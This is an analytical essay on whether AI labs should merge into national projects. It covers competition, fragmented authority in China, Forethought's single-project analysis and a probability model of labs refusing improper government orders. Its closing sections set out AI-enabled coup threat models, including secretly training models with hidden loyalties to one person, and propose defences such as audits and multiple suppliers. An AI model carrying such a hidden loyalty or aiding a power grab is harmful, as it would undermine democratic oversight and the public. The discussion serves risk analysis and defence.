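The cost of training may reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a second project can pay for itself if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and customers will pay $25 billion in total. Two labs that split the market evenly would each earn $12.5 billion and cover their costs. If customers would pay $15 billion, only one lab could cover its costs.

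Employees are another obstacle to a merger. An engineer who objects to a project can resign and, as long as there are several labs, find similar work at a competitor. Refusing would be harder in a national project with no rivals. Situational Awareness accepts that researchers in a government project would face constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave.

This protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Aschenbrenner notes that the head of a lab could eventually seize power without the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A government could use the same automation to carry out an order that engineers would have refused.

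American courts and government departments also take conflicting actions. While most of the Pentagon was removing Claude, a judge blocked the harshest measures against Anthropic and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos. These divisions let a lab seek help from other officials, but they also expose it to pressure from more than one part of the government.

### Fragmented authoritarianism in China

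The Chinese state is divided too, although its courts offer labs far less protection. In 1988 the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg published a study of how China made decisions about energy, including large dams and oil projects. They found that authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces, many of which had equal rank and could not give one another orders. Many offices therefore had to bargain over a large project, and any of them could delay it. If they could not agree, the dispute went to a leader with authority over all of them.

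Scholars call this model "fragmented authoritarianism". Lieberthal himself warned in 1992 that the evidence came mostly from economic policy and that bargaining might matter less in fields such as the military.

China's AI policy has involved many offices from the start. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Ministry of Science and Technology led the work after the 2017 national AI plan, and the internet regulator, the CAC, had only a marginal role. The CAC now approves chatbots, while the Commerce Ministry handles technology exports and the National Development and Reform Commission plans computing infrastructure. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) finds that the responsibilities of the internet, industry and market regulators still overlap.

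Companies also have some influence over the rules. According to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue that regulators, companies and social groups all shape China's safeguards. They argue that firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek do so through their own policies and commercial strategies.

The model helps explain why a plan to merge four Chinese labs would be hard to carry out. Several ministries would have to agree on who would run the new project, and the cities that compete to fund labs would want to keep their jobs and investments. But the model is much less reassuring about an order from Xi Jinping, who stands above the offices that would otherwise bargain. It also has little bearing on a secret request to a single lab, which one security agency could make without consulting the others.

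Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, applies the model to AI and thinks China now has a hybrid system. Local governments treated the 2017 plan as an invitation to build their own AI industries and often put growth ahead of Beijing's security goals. Since 2022 the central government has taken more control of technologies it considers strategic, including advanced chips and AI. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local officials for "reckless investment" and poor coordination.

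Bartley's evidence shows that Beijing wants more control, but is weaker evidence that Beijing has gained it. China aimed to supply 70 per cent of its own semiconductors by 2025, and estimates for 2024 put the share at about 30 per cent. The shortfall may have more to do with money and technology than with disobedience, but it shows that Beijing does not always achieve even its top priorities. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes more generally that research on China has better evidence of orders to coordinate than of what universities and companies then did.

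Yet central policy can quickly change conditions for every company. The Carnegie Endowment describes loose regulation of technology firms until 2020, a crackdown until late 2022, and then looser regulation again to help the economy and let China catch up in AI. Divisions among ministries and cities did not prevent the crackdown. Beijing may therefore find it easier to restrain all its labs at once than to make them work together, because restraint requires less agreement about who should do what.

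### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, considered whether Western labs should merge into one AGI project or stay separate. Their best guess was that a single project would be "probably net bad", but they called their note rough and stressed how uncertain they were.

They looked at three effects:

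- **Racing.** A single project would end the race between Western companies. But regulation could also slow that race, and companies sometimes compete to be safer. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips could speed up American work, but bureaucracy could slow it, and China might respond by creating a single project of its own.
- **Security.** A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. It would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones.
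- **Concentration of power.** A single project would control more resources, and no Western competitor could expose its mistakes or offer customers an alternative. It would also work more closely with the government, because there is only one president and his attention would no longer be split among several labs.

The last effect was decisive for Hadshar and Davidson. A government could build strong internal checks into a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, for example, proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. But Hadshar and Davidson had already argued that such checks are policies that the people in charge can later abandon, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep responding to them.

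Supporters of a single project can argue that if one badly designed model could cause a catastrophe, every additional project adds another chance of one. If four independent labs each had an assumed 5 per cent chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one would be about 19 per cent. A single project would have to be nearly four times as likely as one of those labs to cause an accident to match that risk. But a merger would also remove competitors who might notice the project's mistakes.

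Forethought also suggests compromises, such as a central project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then lets several companies adapt and sell its models. Alternatively, the labs could stay separate but need approval from a common body before training a much more capable model. This would preserve competition while giving that body the power to block every lab.

In January 2026 the organisation published *The International AGI Project Series*, which considers a project run jointly by several governments. The organisation described most of the papers in the series as work in progress that it did not plan to continue.

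### Four labs and an improper order

Having several labs protects the public better against some government orders than others. Suppose a government gives its country's four equally capable labs an order that their managers consider improper, and each lab has a 0.3 chance of refusing. This figure is an assumption, not an estimate for any real lab.

If the government wants a tool for spying on its critics, it needs only one willing lab, so it fails only if all four refuse. If each lab has a 0.3 chance of refusing and the labs decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008, and the government's chance of success is about 0.99.

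If a country has four AI labs and its government wants every chatbot to hide evidence of a massacre, all four labs must comply, because users could otherwise switch to a chatbot that still answered. If each lab has a 0.7 chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all four comply is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

The labs may not decide independently, because they face the same officials, share some investors and see what happens to a competitor that refuses. If all four always made the same choice, the government would succeed with a probability of 0.7 in both cases. The middle column below shows the case in which the labs all make the same choice half the time and decide independently the other half.

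| Labs the government needs | Independent decisions | Same choice half the time | Always the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| At least three | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| All four | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Having more labs makes it harder for a government to impose something on all of them, but easier to find one that will do a particular job. If each of four labs independently had a 60% chance of refusing, the government would still have an 87% chance of finding at least one willing lab. The Pentagon only needed to find willing labs when it replaced Anthropic with other suppliers.

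The government needs a particular lab for some orders, however many others there are. If an agency wants a journalist's conversations with one chatbot, only the lab that stores them can hand them over, so the probability stays at 0.7. The same is true if one lab's model is much better than the rest and the government needs that quality.

Threats can also make labs less likely to refuse. If the government punished one lab so harshly that each other lab's chance of refusing fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the probability that four of those other labs would all comply would rise from 0.24 to 0.66, even if the government did not merge the labs or make them share anything.

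A merger would replace four decisions with one. If the merged project were as likely to refuse as each separate lab, the government would succeed with a probability of 0.7. Orders that previously required every lab would be more likely to succeed than before, while orders that any one lab could have fulfilled would be less likely to succeed. However, if Forethought is right that a single project would work more closely with the government, the project would probably refuse less often. If its probability of refusing were 0.1, both kinds of order would succeed with a probability of 0.9.

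The example leaves out publicity. Suppose officials approach the four labs one at a time, and a lab that refuses has an even chance of exposing the request and ending the attempt. The probability of finding a willing lab before that happens is:

0.7 × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15² + 0.15³) ≈ 0.82

That is lower than 0.99 but higher than the 0.7 the government would face with a single lab. The effect also depends on labs being free to speak, but both countries have laws that can make an intelligence request secret. As Anthropic's case shows, the government may also go ahead with another supplier despite a public refusal.

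Officials could also divide an improper project into parts that look harmless. One lab might supply translation, another face recognition and a third an agent that searches databases, without any of them knowing that the customer was tracking protesters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a study of six AI systems used under different political regimes, found that fragmented systems can also help authoritarian rule, because responsibility spreads among so many parties that it is hard to hold any of them to account. The study did not compare countries by the number of labs, but the same problem could arise when a government buys from several.

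### Several labs as a check on a seizure of power

The most extreme improper order would be to help someone take over the country. Leaders of past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many plots failed because too few did. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do the soldiers' and officials' work, so a small group could seize power without persuading them.

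"AI-Enabled Coups" warns especially about a few people, in a lab or in the government, having exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking. It also warns that someone could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person. Government control of the labs would therefore guard against a chief executive who wanted to seize power, but it could help a president who wanted to do so.

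Their proposals include sharing the most advanced systems with several groups, auditing models for hidden loyalties and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the four-lab example, buying from several suppliers can turn a job that one lab could do into one that needs several labs. If one company's model controlled all of an army's drones, a plotter would have to corrupt only that model. If different units used separately trained models from four companies, the plotter would have to corrupt several of them or risk loyal units fighting back.

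This protection depends on how the army uses the models. If all four models send their recommendations to one command system, a plotter who controls that system does not need to corrupt any of the models. Buying from four labs also does little to stop a president who can lawfully command all the units and require every supplier to remove its limits. To resist that, the models or the people operating them would have to refuse unlawful orders.

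Competing labs can also check one another's models for hidden loyalties. Their engineers have the skills to recognise one and a commercial reason to expose it, but they need access to the model. They could miss a hidden loyalty in a secret military version even if the public version were open to everyone.
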